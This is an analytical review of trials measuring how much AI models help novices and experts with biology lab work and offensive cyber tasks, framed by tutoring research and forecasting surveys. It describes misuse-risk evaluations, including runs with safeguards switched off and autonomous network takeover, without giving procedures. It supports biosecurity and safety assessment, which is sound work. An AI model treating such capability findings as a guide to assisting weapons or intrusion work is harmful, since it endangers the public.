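A RAND study published the same year, which Gupta and colleagues summarise, assigned 15 small teams to plan with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. It found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64), but with so few teams it could have detected only a very large effect. Both studies used models that are very weak by current standards, so they are best read as evidence about early chatbots.

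Anthropic has published the most recent comparisons, mostly with highly trained people. As *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out, the company already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, so its newer tests measure what the models add for experts. As a result, there is less public evidence on novices using current models than on novices using the models of 2025. The review urges the company to run larger trials with people.

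The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates had up to 16 hours to write a detailed laboratory plan. Twelve used Mythos Preview, ten used an older model and six had only the internet. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Mythos Preview group scored 0.64 on average and the internet-only group 0.37, a difference Anthropic calls significant. Nobody produced a complete plan. The Mythos Preview group made an average of 4.3 of 18 possible errors that would each have ruined the project, compared with 6.6 for the group using the older model.

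The model working alone made an average of 4.0 such errors over five attempts, about the same as the biologists who used it. A doctorate in biology therefore added little or nothing to the model's result on this task. None of the biologists had weapons or defence experience, so the trial does not show what a specialist in this work would have added.

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to test the same model. Several independently concluded that it helped most where the user knew least. One cautioned that this might partly be an illusion, since people find it hard to recognise errors outside their own field. Both could be true, because a novice has more to gain from the model and also cannot tell how much of its output is wrong. Users' own ratings of how much a model helped will therefore overstate the gain more for novices than for experts.

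Two later exercises tested whether expertise still mattered when everyone had a model. In both, each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models and had 16 hours to complete a legitimate task, designing a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. In the version Anthropic reported in June 2026 for Claude Mythos 5, three teams included a plant disease specialist and three a general microbiologist. Two of the generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams. In the version Anthropic reported in September for Claude Mythos 5.1, two specialist teams scored marginally higher than three generalist teams, but graders could not reliably tell their work apart.

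Anthropic suggests the June result shows that the model cancelled the specialists' advantage. If specialists and generalists were equally good, generalist teams would take the top two of six places by chance one time in five. The result is therefore weak evidence that generalists are better, and reasonable evidence that any advantage for specialists was not large. But every team used a model, so nobody knows how big the specialists' advantage would have been without one. All the generalists also had doctorates in biology, so the result is little evidence of how someone with no training would do.

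The same cards contain evidence that skill still matters. In the June card's chemistry tests, the model performed in proportion to the user's expertise, although "non-experts", who seem to have had doctorates in other fields, also did significantly better with it than an internet-only group. In the September card, people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. The specialists in the crop exercise kept a modest advantage because they noticed small technical problems the model had not mentioned. This fits the forecast that novices would be worse at catching errors.

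| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Outcome | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 small teams | Internet against internet plus a model | No reliable difference in plans | p = 0.64; models from 2023 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Internet against internet plus GPT-4 | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for experts, 0.25 for students | Neither gain significant |
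| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Web against web plus models | About 5% to over 17% correct; 0.79 SD | 0.53 to 1.06 SD; ten people behind the expert comparison |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with a little training | Web against a model, for new and revised plans | Confirmed uplift in one of four domains | Usually misses gains below about 0.7 SD |
| Reflection | 20 people without science training | Two models, no internet-only group | 17 of 20 scored zero | Cannot measure uplift |
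| Anthropic, April 2026 | 28 biologists with doctorates | Internet against an older and a newer model | 0.37 without a model, 0.64 with the newer one | Six people in the control group |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Six teams of two | Specialists against generalists, all with a model | Two of three generalist teams came top | No group without a model |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Five teams of two | The same | Specialists marginally ahead | No group without a model |

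The table only partly supports the forecast for written tasks. The one trial with a precise estimate found a gain above 0.5 SD, and the largest trial could not have reliably detected a gain of that size. The evidence is mixed on whether novices or experts gain more. Experts gained more than novices in the OpenAI trial, while the specialists who tested Mythos Preview thought that less knowledgeable users gained more. Neither observation is strong enough to overturn the starting assumption that both groups gain equally in SD.

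### Cyber tasks and the limit of the tutoring comparison

Controlled trials that give novices and experts a model for offensive cyber work are rarer than the biology trials. Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports one with 62 employees, 31 with experience in offensive security and 31 without. Each participant attempted one simulated exercise with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with Llama 3 as well. Neither novices nor experts completed significantly more of the exercise with the model.

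Participants had already practised once when they received the model, so the fixed order of the exercises should have favoured it. The lack of a clear gain is therefore fair evidence that a leading open model of 2024 did not help much. It is very poor evidence about the models of 2026, which can do most of the work the participants were attempting.

The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that the two OpenAI models took control of its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April 2026.

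We cannot describe a change like this in terms of tutoring. Suppose a novice would succeed at such a task one time in a thousand. An improvement of 0.37 SD, the pooled effect of tutoring, would raise the chance to about two in a thousand. The novice could instead start a model that does the task, without learning anything. If the model succeeded 90% of the time, the gain would be about 5 SD, two and a half times Bloom's claim. If it succeeded every time, the odds of success would be infinite and the formula would give no answer.

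In the delegation formula, this is where the share of the task handed to the model reaches one. Success then depends only on how often the model is right. An expert and a novice who both hand over the whole task should have the same success rate, so the risk ratio is far larger for the novice. The biology trials came close to this on some tasks. Novices with models matched an average model on the pathogen questions, and biologists with doctorates did about as well as the model alone on their laboratory plan.

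Cyber work probably reached this point first because a computer gives immediate feedback, which a written biology plan does not. The model can run a command, see that it failed and try something else, completing the cycle of attempt, correction and second attempt that a tutor supervises.

The institute's result does not show that a novice could do the same to a real company. No novices took part. The institute's own staff set up the runs with the models' safeguards switched off, and no defenders were watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Under more realistic conditions, the user's skill could matter more, and a trial would have to change these conditions one at a time to find out how much. The most informative design would compare three groups instead of the usual two: novices with a model, experts with a model, and the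 model on its own. Tutoring research may still help to estimate what a novice could learn where the experts do better, but it has nothing more to contribute where all three success rates are equal, because the user's training no longer matters there.

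## Uplift trials in the physical laboratory

Novices can hand in a model's written answer, but they have to do laboratory work themselves. Laboratory trials are therefore the proper test of the forecast gain of 0.1 to 0.5 SD on hands-on tasks. Only one of these trials is large. Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026.

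### Eight weeks without a teacher

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques in the trial. Four in five were undergraduates, and participants averaged a little under five on the 30-point scale of biology experience. They were randomly assigned to two groups, with 77 given AI models and the internet and 76 given the internet alone.

The conditions imitated those of a person working without expert help. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. They had to find a procedure, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers blocked email and messaging, and asked participants not to study the tasks at home. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked.

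The group with models could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI that was current in mid-2025, and got two newer ones late in the trial. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off, so safeguards are unlikely to explain a small effect. Before random assignment, everyone took the same four-hour course on using language models. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from, because two couriers had shuffled the samples.

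Three of the five tasks made up the "core sequence": cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing in the laboratory), molecular cloning (copying pieces of DNA), and a production task open only to people who had succeeded at cell culture. The other two were a warm-up in pipetting (handling small volumes of liquid accurately) and a measurement task that opened later. All the materials were low-risk.

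### What the two groups completed

The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing the whole core sequence. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed it. The table gives the results for each task. Its last column converts them to SD with the formula used for the forecast, and the intervals in that column are approximate.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio | Effect in SD (95% interval) |
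|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | −0.14 (−0.89 to 0.61) |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.14 (−0.29 to 0.58) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.32 (−0.04 to 0.68) |
| Cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | −0.11 (−0.58 to 0.36) |
| Production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.28 (−0.22 to 0.78) |
| Measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.27 (−0.37 to 0.92) |

Every interval in the last column includes both zero and 0.35 SD, the central value for ordinary tutoring. The result for any single task is therefore consistent with the model giving no help and with it helping as much as ordinary tutoring does.

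Cell culture comes closest to a clear result, with a P value of 0.059, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Hong and colleagues had planned one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit, and a two-sided test would give a P value roughly twice as large. They also did not correct for testing several tasks. But the main analysis counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. Among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without (P = 0.025), a difference of about 0.47 SD. Comparing only the people who stayed can bias a trial, but 64 people stayed in each group, so differences in who left probably matter little.

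People with models also finished cell culture sooner. Half of them had succeeded after 31 days, compared with 45 days for the control group. The trial stopped after eight weeks, so the control group might have closed part of the gap in success rates with more time. More attempts alone probably would not have closed it, because the typical successful person needed three attempts with a model and four without.

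### Nine successes and a pooled estimate

The main result is weak because so few people succeeded. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core sequence, and chose about 75 people per group on that basis. Forecasters in a companion study had also expected higher rates than those observed. Only nine people succeeded, so one or two lucky participants can change the comparison substantially, as Active Site points out. If two more people with models had succeeded, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

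Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that a trial with this success rate had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which is equivalent to 0.38 SD, almost exactly the pooled effect of human tutoring. So if the models had helped as much as tutors typically do, the trial would have failed to detect it on this measure about two times in three.

After seeing the results, the researchers chose a statistical model that combined all five tasks. The model uses partial pooling, which assumes that the effects on different tasks are similar, so it pulls a noisy result on one task towards the others. It also allows for some participants being more capable than others on all tasks. For a typical laboratory task of this kind, it estimates a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model's assumptions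 hold).

The same statistical model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The estimate is above 1 because four of the five tasks went better with AI, and the method treats the poor result on the core sequence as mostly bad luck. That is reasonable with only nine successes, but less so if AI models are worse at helping with cloning than with other tasks, and the transcripts later gave some reason to think they are.

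A risk ratio of 1.42 raises a 12% success rate to 17%, a gain of 0.23 SD. The interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.67 SD. The estimate is inside the forecast range but below its central guess of 20%. This agreement is only weak support for the forecast, which was made after the trial. The upper end of the interval is more useful because it is below VanLehn's average for human tutors (0.79 SD) and far below Bloom's 2 SD. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers.

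The contrast with written tasks is sharper. Zhang and colleagues also tested models from mid-2025, and their novices gained 0.79 SD. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* takes such results as a sign that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The tutoring account predicts a difference in this direction, but the two intervals overlap, and the participants, tasks and time limits all differed. A firmer test would give the same people both kinds of task.

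### More progress, few more successes

Hong and colleagues divided each task after the warm-up into steps and recorded how far each participant got, because a success rate doesn't measure partial progress, such as completing four steps out of five. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, all but the last step of cloning.

The 21 leads are weaker evidence than they sound because they are far from independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has already passed the first four, so an early lead carries over into later steps. A better summary comes from an analysis that estimated, for each task, the probability that people with models tended to get further. The estimates ranged from 81% to 96%. None of them would settle the matter alone, but they all favor the people with models.

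More participants started each task when they had access to a model. Like a human tutor, a chatbot can work through the first steps with a beginner who cannot get started. A web search can also help, but the beginner has to know what to search for.

The forecast was also that people would gain most from help with finding information and planning, and least from help with physical execution. The early lead fits this, but the prediction is hard to test task by task because participants chose what to work on and tasks opened on different days. Someone who abandoned cloning to spend more time on cell culture would lower the success rate for cloning and raise it for cell culture, however much the models helped with either.

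### Heavier use, prior experience and video

Neither the amount of model use nor the number of images participants uploaded predicted success at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to analyse. Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (word fragments) over the eight weeks. If the models helped, heavier users might have been expected to do better.

Participants who used the help more did not clearly succeed more often. Each additional SD of use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. There are at least two possible explanations. The help may have been worth little, so more of it added nothing. Or people who were struggling may have asked more questions, and their difficulties offset the benefit. Tutoring researchers face the same problem, since pupils tend to ask for help when they are stuck. The trial assigned access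 at random but let participants choose how much to use it, so the result does not show which explanation is correct.

Prior experience made no detectable difference to the gain either. Each additional SD of biology experience multiplied the models' odds ratio by 0.68, which would mean the least experienced gained most, but the interval ran from 0.34 to 1.36. Everyone in the trial was a beginner, so experience varied little and a real relationship would be hard to detect. The result is consistent with the starting assumption that different kinds of novice gain about the same number of SDs, but it is too weak to confirm that assumption.

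The best predictor of success was a test of non-verbal reasoning, in which people complete visual patterns. Scoring one SD higher on the test was associated with 1.91 times the odds of success at cell culture. This is equivalent to an effect of about 0.36 SD, slightly more than the 0.32 SD effect of having the models. The test did not predict who benefited from the models. Simonsmeier and colleagues similarly found that prior knowledge predicts people's final performance well but their gains poorly. The evidence on reasoning is weaker because only 127 participants took the test, and they took it at the end of the study.

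Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because participants with access to three companies' chatbots could split their votes among them. These participants also used the models more often than any single website. But they still watched videos, which suggests that the videos gave them something the chatbots did not.

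The trials of hand skills suggest why participants found video helpful. A video shows a movement at full speed, including its rhythm and the position of the hands, so the viewer does not have to turn a sentence into an action. It also shows what a normal result looks like, which a beginner needs in order to notice an abnormal one. Hong and colleagues similarly argue that demonstration may convey tacit knowledge better than text. The trial's strongest support for the view that words alone have limits at the bench rests on what participants thought had helped them, and people judge this badly. Between the second and eighth weeks, the control group became more convinced that models would have helped, while the people who had models became less convinced.

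### Where the cloning task failed

Cloning is the one task on which people with models did slightly worse. To find out why, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND published in November, used notebooks and conversations to reconstruct what the participants with models had done. The task included a choice that participants could make entirely on a computer, before any bench work. The notebooks provided evidence against the earlier impression that bench work was the main obstacle. That impression came from the trial's original coding, which had credited nearly everyone who requested materials with the right choice.

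| Stage reached by the group with models | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right selection | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

In this task, 27 people failed at the selection, 4 at the method and 17 at the bench. Of the 29 people whose approach could have worked, 12 succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, and that wrong advice from the models explains part of the low uplift. They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better.

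The 41% success rate among the 29 people who had the right approach could well be higher than the whole group would have achieved with it, because those 29 may also have been more capable at the bench. The analysis also classified people by their last attempt, so someone who chose the right approach, failed to carry it out, blamed the approach and switched to a wrong one would count as a failure of selection. Nobody knows how many people did this, but it would make the hands-on problem look smaller than it was. The 41% could also be too low, because people who found the right approach late had less time for repeated attempts, and an earlier start might have raised their success rate.

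The published counts also cover only the group with access to models. Under the original coding, the two groups made the right selection at similar rates. If that held up under the stricter coding, the models were about as unreliable as a novice with a search engine, and the trial would show that the models failed to help more than that they did harm.

### Missing skill or wrong advice

Novices in the trial may have lacked manual skill that no chatbot could give them, in which case better models will change little. Alternatively, the chatbots may have misled novices who had enough skill for a fair chance of success. If so, a repeat of the trial today would show a larger effect.

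The cell culture result fits poorly with the first reading. If manual skill were the barrier, this task should have been among the worst. The researchers expected it to be difficult because beginners usually learn it from a mentor, and the surgical and dental trials also suggested it would be. Yet 55% of the control group succeeded using only the web, and the people with models did better still. Beginners can learn hand skills without an expert if they can detect their faults soon enough to correct them, and a person tending cells can check repeatedly whether they are thriving.

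The 17 people who failed at the bench with the right approach are the best evidence for the first reading. Everyone with the right approach had got past the part of the task that a model could do for them, and 59% still failed. Some may have received other wrong advice at the bench or run out of time, but missing skill could still explain many of the failures.

The tutoring evidence supports the second reading mainly by showing how unusual the participants' situation was. Unlike the pupils with geometry software and the dental students who had ChatGPT in place of teachers, they had nobody to check the hints for errors. When a cloning attempt failed, they usually learned the next day that the product was wrong, but not which decision had caused the failure. Because this feedback was answer-based, a wrong choice at the start could go uncorrected through several attempts.

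So both readings are partly right, and the counts allow a rough estimate of how much each matters. Suppose a better model had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right selection and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench. About 25 would have succeeded, or 32% of the whole group, compared with 18% of the controls. That is a gain of 0.41 SD, inside the forecast range. If better advice had also persuaded the other 17 to start, and they had succeeded at the same rate, the group's success rate would have reached 41%, a gain of 0.63 SD. This is above the forecast range but below the 0.8 SD that would count clearly against the forecast.

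Assuming that everyone had the same chance at the bench as the 29 tends to overstate the models' effect, while assuming that a better model would not help at the bench at all tends to understate it. The small difference between weak and strong models in the trial by Northcutt and colleagues gives some support to the second assumption, but that trial used exam questions, and diagnosing a failed experiment from a poor description is harder.

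Better advice on cloning also would not have raised the main outcome by much. The core sequence requires completing all three tasks, and only 18% of the group with models succeeded at the production task. Unless newer models also improve that figure, fewer than one novice in five would complete the sequence, however good the advice on the other two tasks.

### Smaller laboratory studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a similar experiment that preceded Active Site's trial. Ethan Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran it with ten staff members who had never worked in a laboratory. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had the internet alone. Each had two attempts at a routine three-day task in biological research.

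| Outcome | With the model | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completed it within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the first row, in the model's favour, about one time in four. When people had a second attempt, the risk ratio fell from 3 to 1.3. Mathematically, the ratio should fall as people get more attempts, but results from ten people can only illustrate this.

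Staff also stepped in when participants were stuck, so both groups had some expert help. The researchers thought this was one reason the controls did so well, and concluded that the task had been too easy to reveal much uplift. The pilot is therefore poor evidence about the size of uplift, but its observations of how participants worked are more useful.

An early version of the study gave volunteers a model that they could talk to and that watched them through a camera. The volunteers found it distracting, even though a camera should in principle remove a chatbot's main handicap at the bench, that it cannot see the work. The model interrupted them and sometimes gave confidently wrong guidance, the camera was hard to position, and most people ended up relying on text. The researchers switched to a text-only model, but participants said its replies were too long and that reading them slowed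 the work. Interfaces have improved since, and the researchers expect vision and voice to become essential for a laboratory assistant. Still, the experience weakens the assumption that a camera is enough to turn a chatbot into the kind of tutor that worked in the surgical simulators. Those tutors measured exact quantities and gave one short instruction at a time.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a more alarming result in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult laboratory procedure as non-experts with the internet. The institute also reported from internal studies that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with access to AI (a "wet lab" is a laboratory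 for physical experiments).

The first finding concerns a written product, although the institute tested that product in a laboratory. The fivefold gain is larger than the 3.5-fold gain in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues found, and both tasks are of a kind where a novice can use the model's text directly. The second finding describes what novices can do with AI, but measuring uplift also requires knowing how they would do without it. In Active Site's trial, more than half of the novices without AI succeeded at a task that specialists had expected to be hard. The institute's result could therefore reflect either large uplift or a task that was easier than it looked.

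Hong and colleagues list the institute's work and Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) among the earlier laboratory studies that were either short or very small, with ten participants or fewer. None of these studies outweighs the larger trial as evidence of the size of the effect, though the institute's finding on written plans agrees with the other evidence on written tasks.

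### Newer models and trained scientists

No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with the models of 2026. The existing trial shows why the evidence lags. According to METR, it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from companies' release schedules, and using them to check whether cheaper automated tests are accurate. Active Site intends to repeat its study.

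In the meantime, evidence about newer models comes from tests without novices. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading AI agents the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics, each up to the point where the laboratory had to choose its next experiment. The agents had to make that choice, and biologists had turned the laboratory's actual decision into a list of criteria for scoring it. The best two, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. A sensible choice that differed from the laboratory's would lose marks, so the score somewhat understates their ability.

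The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced scientist could supply such a hint, but a novice would not know that one was needed. Tutoring researchers found the same difficulty in pupils who do not know what to ask. On this evidence, the newest models may have eliminated many of the factual mistakes that hurt novices in 2025 while still depending on the user for some of the judgement.

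OpenAI introduced a related test in November 2026, with 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw laboratory data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that everyday work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which earlier tests built on images selected for scientific papers may miss. A novice's results are likely to be more ambiguous than a professional's, so a model that reads tidy data perfectly could still misdiagnose a novice's failed attempt.

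The larger gap is in trials of trained scientists. By mid-2026 nobody had published a laboratory trial that compared experts with and without AI, and none appears to have come out since. METR gives several reasons. Expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and research that could be misused needs closer oversight. The prediction that experts gain about as many standard deviations as novices, but with smaller risk ratios, remains untested in the laboratory.

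The existing studies suggest a better design for the next trial with novices. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend splitting a task into segments and having every participant attempt each one, even after failing the previous one. In a cloning trial, everyone would receive the right selection and method at the start of the bench work. If people with 2026 models then did no better than controls at the bench, the failures there would more likely be due to missing skill. A third group using the 2025 models would show how much of any improvement came from the models. METR notes that adding another model costs little once a trial has recruited its participants.

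## From trial participants to malicious actors

Repeating the laboratory trial with newer models would give a better estimate of uplift, but harm also depends on how many people try and how often. A model that doubles a novice's chance of success adds little danger if hardly anyone tries. Even if a model doesn't change that chance, it can add danger by leading more people to try or letting each of them try more often.

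### Four quantities between uplift and harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split the risk from cyber attacks into four factors:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Uplift trials measure only the chance of success, which is one of four factors that multiply to give expected harm. If a model raised all four by 30%, expected harm would be 2.9 times as high (1.3⁴), but a trial would measure a risk ratio of only 1.3. Conversely, a model that doubled the chance of success would leave expected harm unchanged if better policing halved the number of attempts.

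Murray and colleagues modelled nine types of attack. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated four factors for one type, and language models simulating experts produced estimates on a larger scale. In seven of the nine models, 2025 AI systems raised expected harm compared with no AI. All four factors contributed to the increase, and AI did not consistently favour either low-skill or high-skill attackers. The team advises against basing decisions on its exact figures.

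The human experts disagreed much more about how AI changes the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage than about how it changes the chance of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a count has no such limit. Still, uplift trials reduce uncertainty about the chance of success, the factor on which these experts already agreed most.

### Volunteers and people who intend harm

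A trial's success rate also depends on its participants and conditions. METR notes that the Active Site trial tested only one threat model, a novice attempting unfamiliar laboratory work, and that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

Hong and colleagues paid the volunteers by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and the volunteers attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. Even so, 25 of the 153 stopped early or missed too many sessions. Unsupervised learners persist much less. Most pupils offered free tutoring on demand never used it, and most people who enrol in a free online course do not finish it. Someone who intends harm also has no timetable or attendance pay, so the share who would work through 39 four-hour sessions is probably far below the trial's 84%.

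However, the few who persist without pay may be more capable or more determined than the trial's paid volunteers. Suppose 100 novices start a difficult project alone and 10 are still working on it after two months. Applying the trial's success rate of about 7% to all 100 gives seven successes, which is too many because 90 gave up. Applying it to the remaining 10 gives 0.7, which may be too few. If their true rate were 20%, two would succeed.

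A model could also change how many people persist, which a trial that pays people to attend can hardly detect. If help with the early obstacles kept 15 of the 100 going instead of 10, expected successes would rise by half even with the same success rate among those who stayed. There is some reason to expect this, since more volunteers started each task in the group with models. But that group became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping, and an unpaid person who felt that way might well stop.

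The table sets out the other main differences. The last two columns are judgements about direction, since no study has measured them.

| Difference | In the laboratory trial | For someone who intends harm | Chance of success | Model's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | Equipped laboratory with materials in stock | Has to find or create one | Lower | Untested |
| Time | 156 hours, no study at home | No fixed limit | Higher | Probably smaller, if people without models catch up |
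| Safety | Trained officers always present | Nobody to prevent accidents | Lower | Unclear |
| Help from people | Forbidden | Possible, but risky to ask for | Higher for those who find it | Larger for those who dare not ask |
| Practice with AI | Four hours of training | Could be years | Higher | Larger |
| Background | Mostly science undergraduates | Varied | Lower for most people | Unclear |

For physical work, the lack of a laboratory probably matters most. Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not show that participants could set up a working laboratory, or complete a whole project, without more expertise or resources. Suppose a model raises success from 12% to 20% among people who already have a laboratory, but only one person in ten could set one up. Success among everyone who tries then rises from 1.2% to 2%. The risk ratio stays the same, but the absolute gain is a tenth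 as large. For cybercrime, this difference almost disappears because the workplace is a computer and attackers lose little when an attempt fails.

The need for secrecy has opposing effects on uplift. A student who is stuck can ask a teacher, but someone with a criminal purpose takes a risk whenever they ask another person for help, so a chatbot is more useful to them than to the student. However, AI companies investigate suspicious accounts, and someone who fears this will ask fewer or vaguer questions and get worse help.

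Practice with AI is the main reason to think trials understate what a model can do. METR notes that many people are slow to learn to use a model well, and that outside developers may need months to build tools that make it more useful. Hong and colleagues therefore say their estimate may not be a suitable measure of the worst case. But trials have often used models without their usual safeguards, and in that respect they overstate the help a member of the public would get.

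### What forecasters expected

While the laboratory trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's main result. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table gives the median forecasts of the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks, and the effect size that each pair of medians implies under the earlier formula.

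| | Internet only | With models | Implied effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 0.55 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 0.43 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 0.24 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | −0.14 |

The overall forecast implies that a chatbot would help a novice in the lab almost as much as a certified teacher helps a pupil (0.59 SD). That is well above the pooled effect of tutoring and slightly above the 0.1 to 0.5 SD that tutoring research suggests for hands-on tasks. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science.

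Superforecasters' predictions were closest to the observed rates, followed by those of biosecurity experts and then virologists. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The same order appeared in more than three-quarters of the samples that Parry and colleagues simulated by redrawing from their data, so it is plausible but far from certain.

The ranking is based on success rates. In SD, shown in the last column, virologists expected the smallest uplift, and their implied effect of 0.24 SD is very close to the 0.23 SD that the trial's pooled analysis implies for a typical task. Their large error was about novices working alone, when they expected 30% to finish and only 6.6% did. The close match in SD may be luck, and the median forecasts for the two groups of novices may not come from the same virologist. But people who work in laboratories might well know how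 little advice helps at the bench and have forgotten how often beginners fail.

The forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. The median was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of them learned the results of the trial and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had forecast the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The change is small compared with the disagreement in the first survey, in which the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%.

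Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters how a larger uplift would change their estimates of outbreak risk. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, the median estimate would be 0.7%. That is roughly double the 0.3% that forecasters gave if only 5% succeeded with models. If 50% succeeded with models, the median estimate would be 1.3%.

Forecasters answered as if novices' laboratory skill governed about a third of the risk, which explains why a fivefold uplift would only roughly double it. Suppose that a share *s* of the risk rises in proportion to novices' success in the laboratory and the rest does not change. A fivefold uplift then multiplies the total by 1 + 4*s*. An increase from 0.3% to 0.7% is a factor of 2.3, so *s* is about a third. A tenfold uplift multiplies the total by 1 + 9*s*, and the increase to 1.3% gives a share of 37%. The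 rest of the risk presumably comes from accidents, states and trained people, and a trial of novices provides little information about these.

A fivefold uplift from a base of 5% would require an effect of about 1 SD, more than human tutors achieve on average. Most forecasters did not expect an uplift that large soon. After seeing the results, forecasters gave a median forecast for the group with models of 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

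An earlier survey erred in the opposite direction. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. The median respondent thought models would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the researchers found that models already had. Experts lowered the 1.5% estimate to 0.4% if developers adopted safeguards and governments required screening of orders for genetic material.

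So forecasters underestimated what models knew and overestimated how much that knowledge would help a beginner in the lab. Anyone who predicts risk from models' test scores alone will tend to overestimate that help again. Relying only on the 2025 laboratory result could lead to underestimating what newer models know, because the trial provides little evidence about models released after it.

### Whose uplift matters

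Biosecurity researchers disagree about whether to worry more about novices or about people with training. People who accept the results of every published trial can still disagree about this, because the expected number of successes also depends on how many people try. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Group | People who try | Success without a model | Success with a model | Successes added |
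|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1 |
| People with some relevant training | 100 | 2% | 4% | 2 |
| Experts | 10 | 20% | 30% | 1 |

Novices and experts each add one expected success, although novices have the larger risk ratio and experts the larger gain in percentage points. All three gains are between 0.3 and 0.4 SD, so help as effective as ordinary tutoring could produce any of them.

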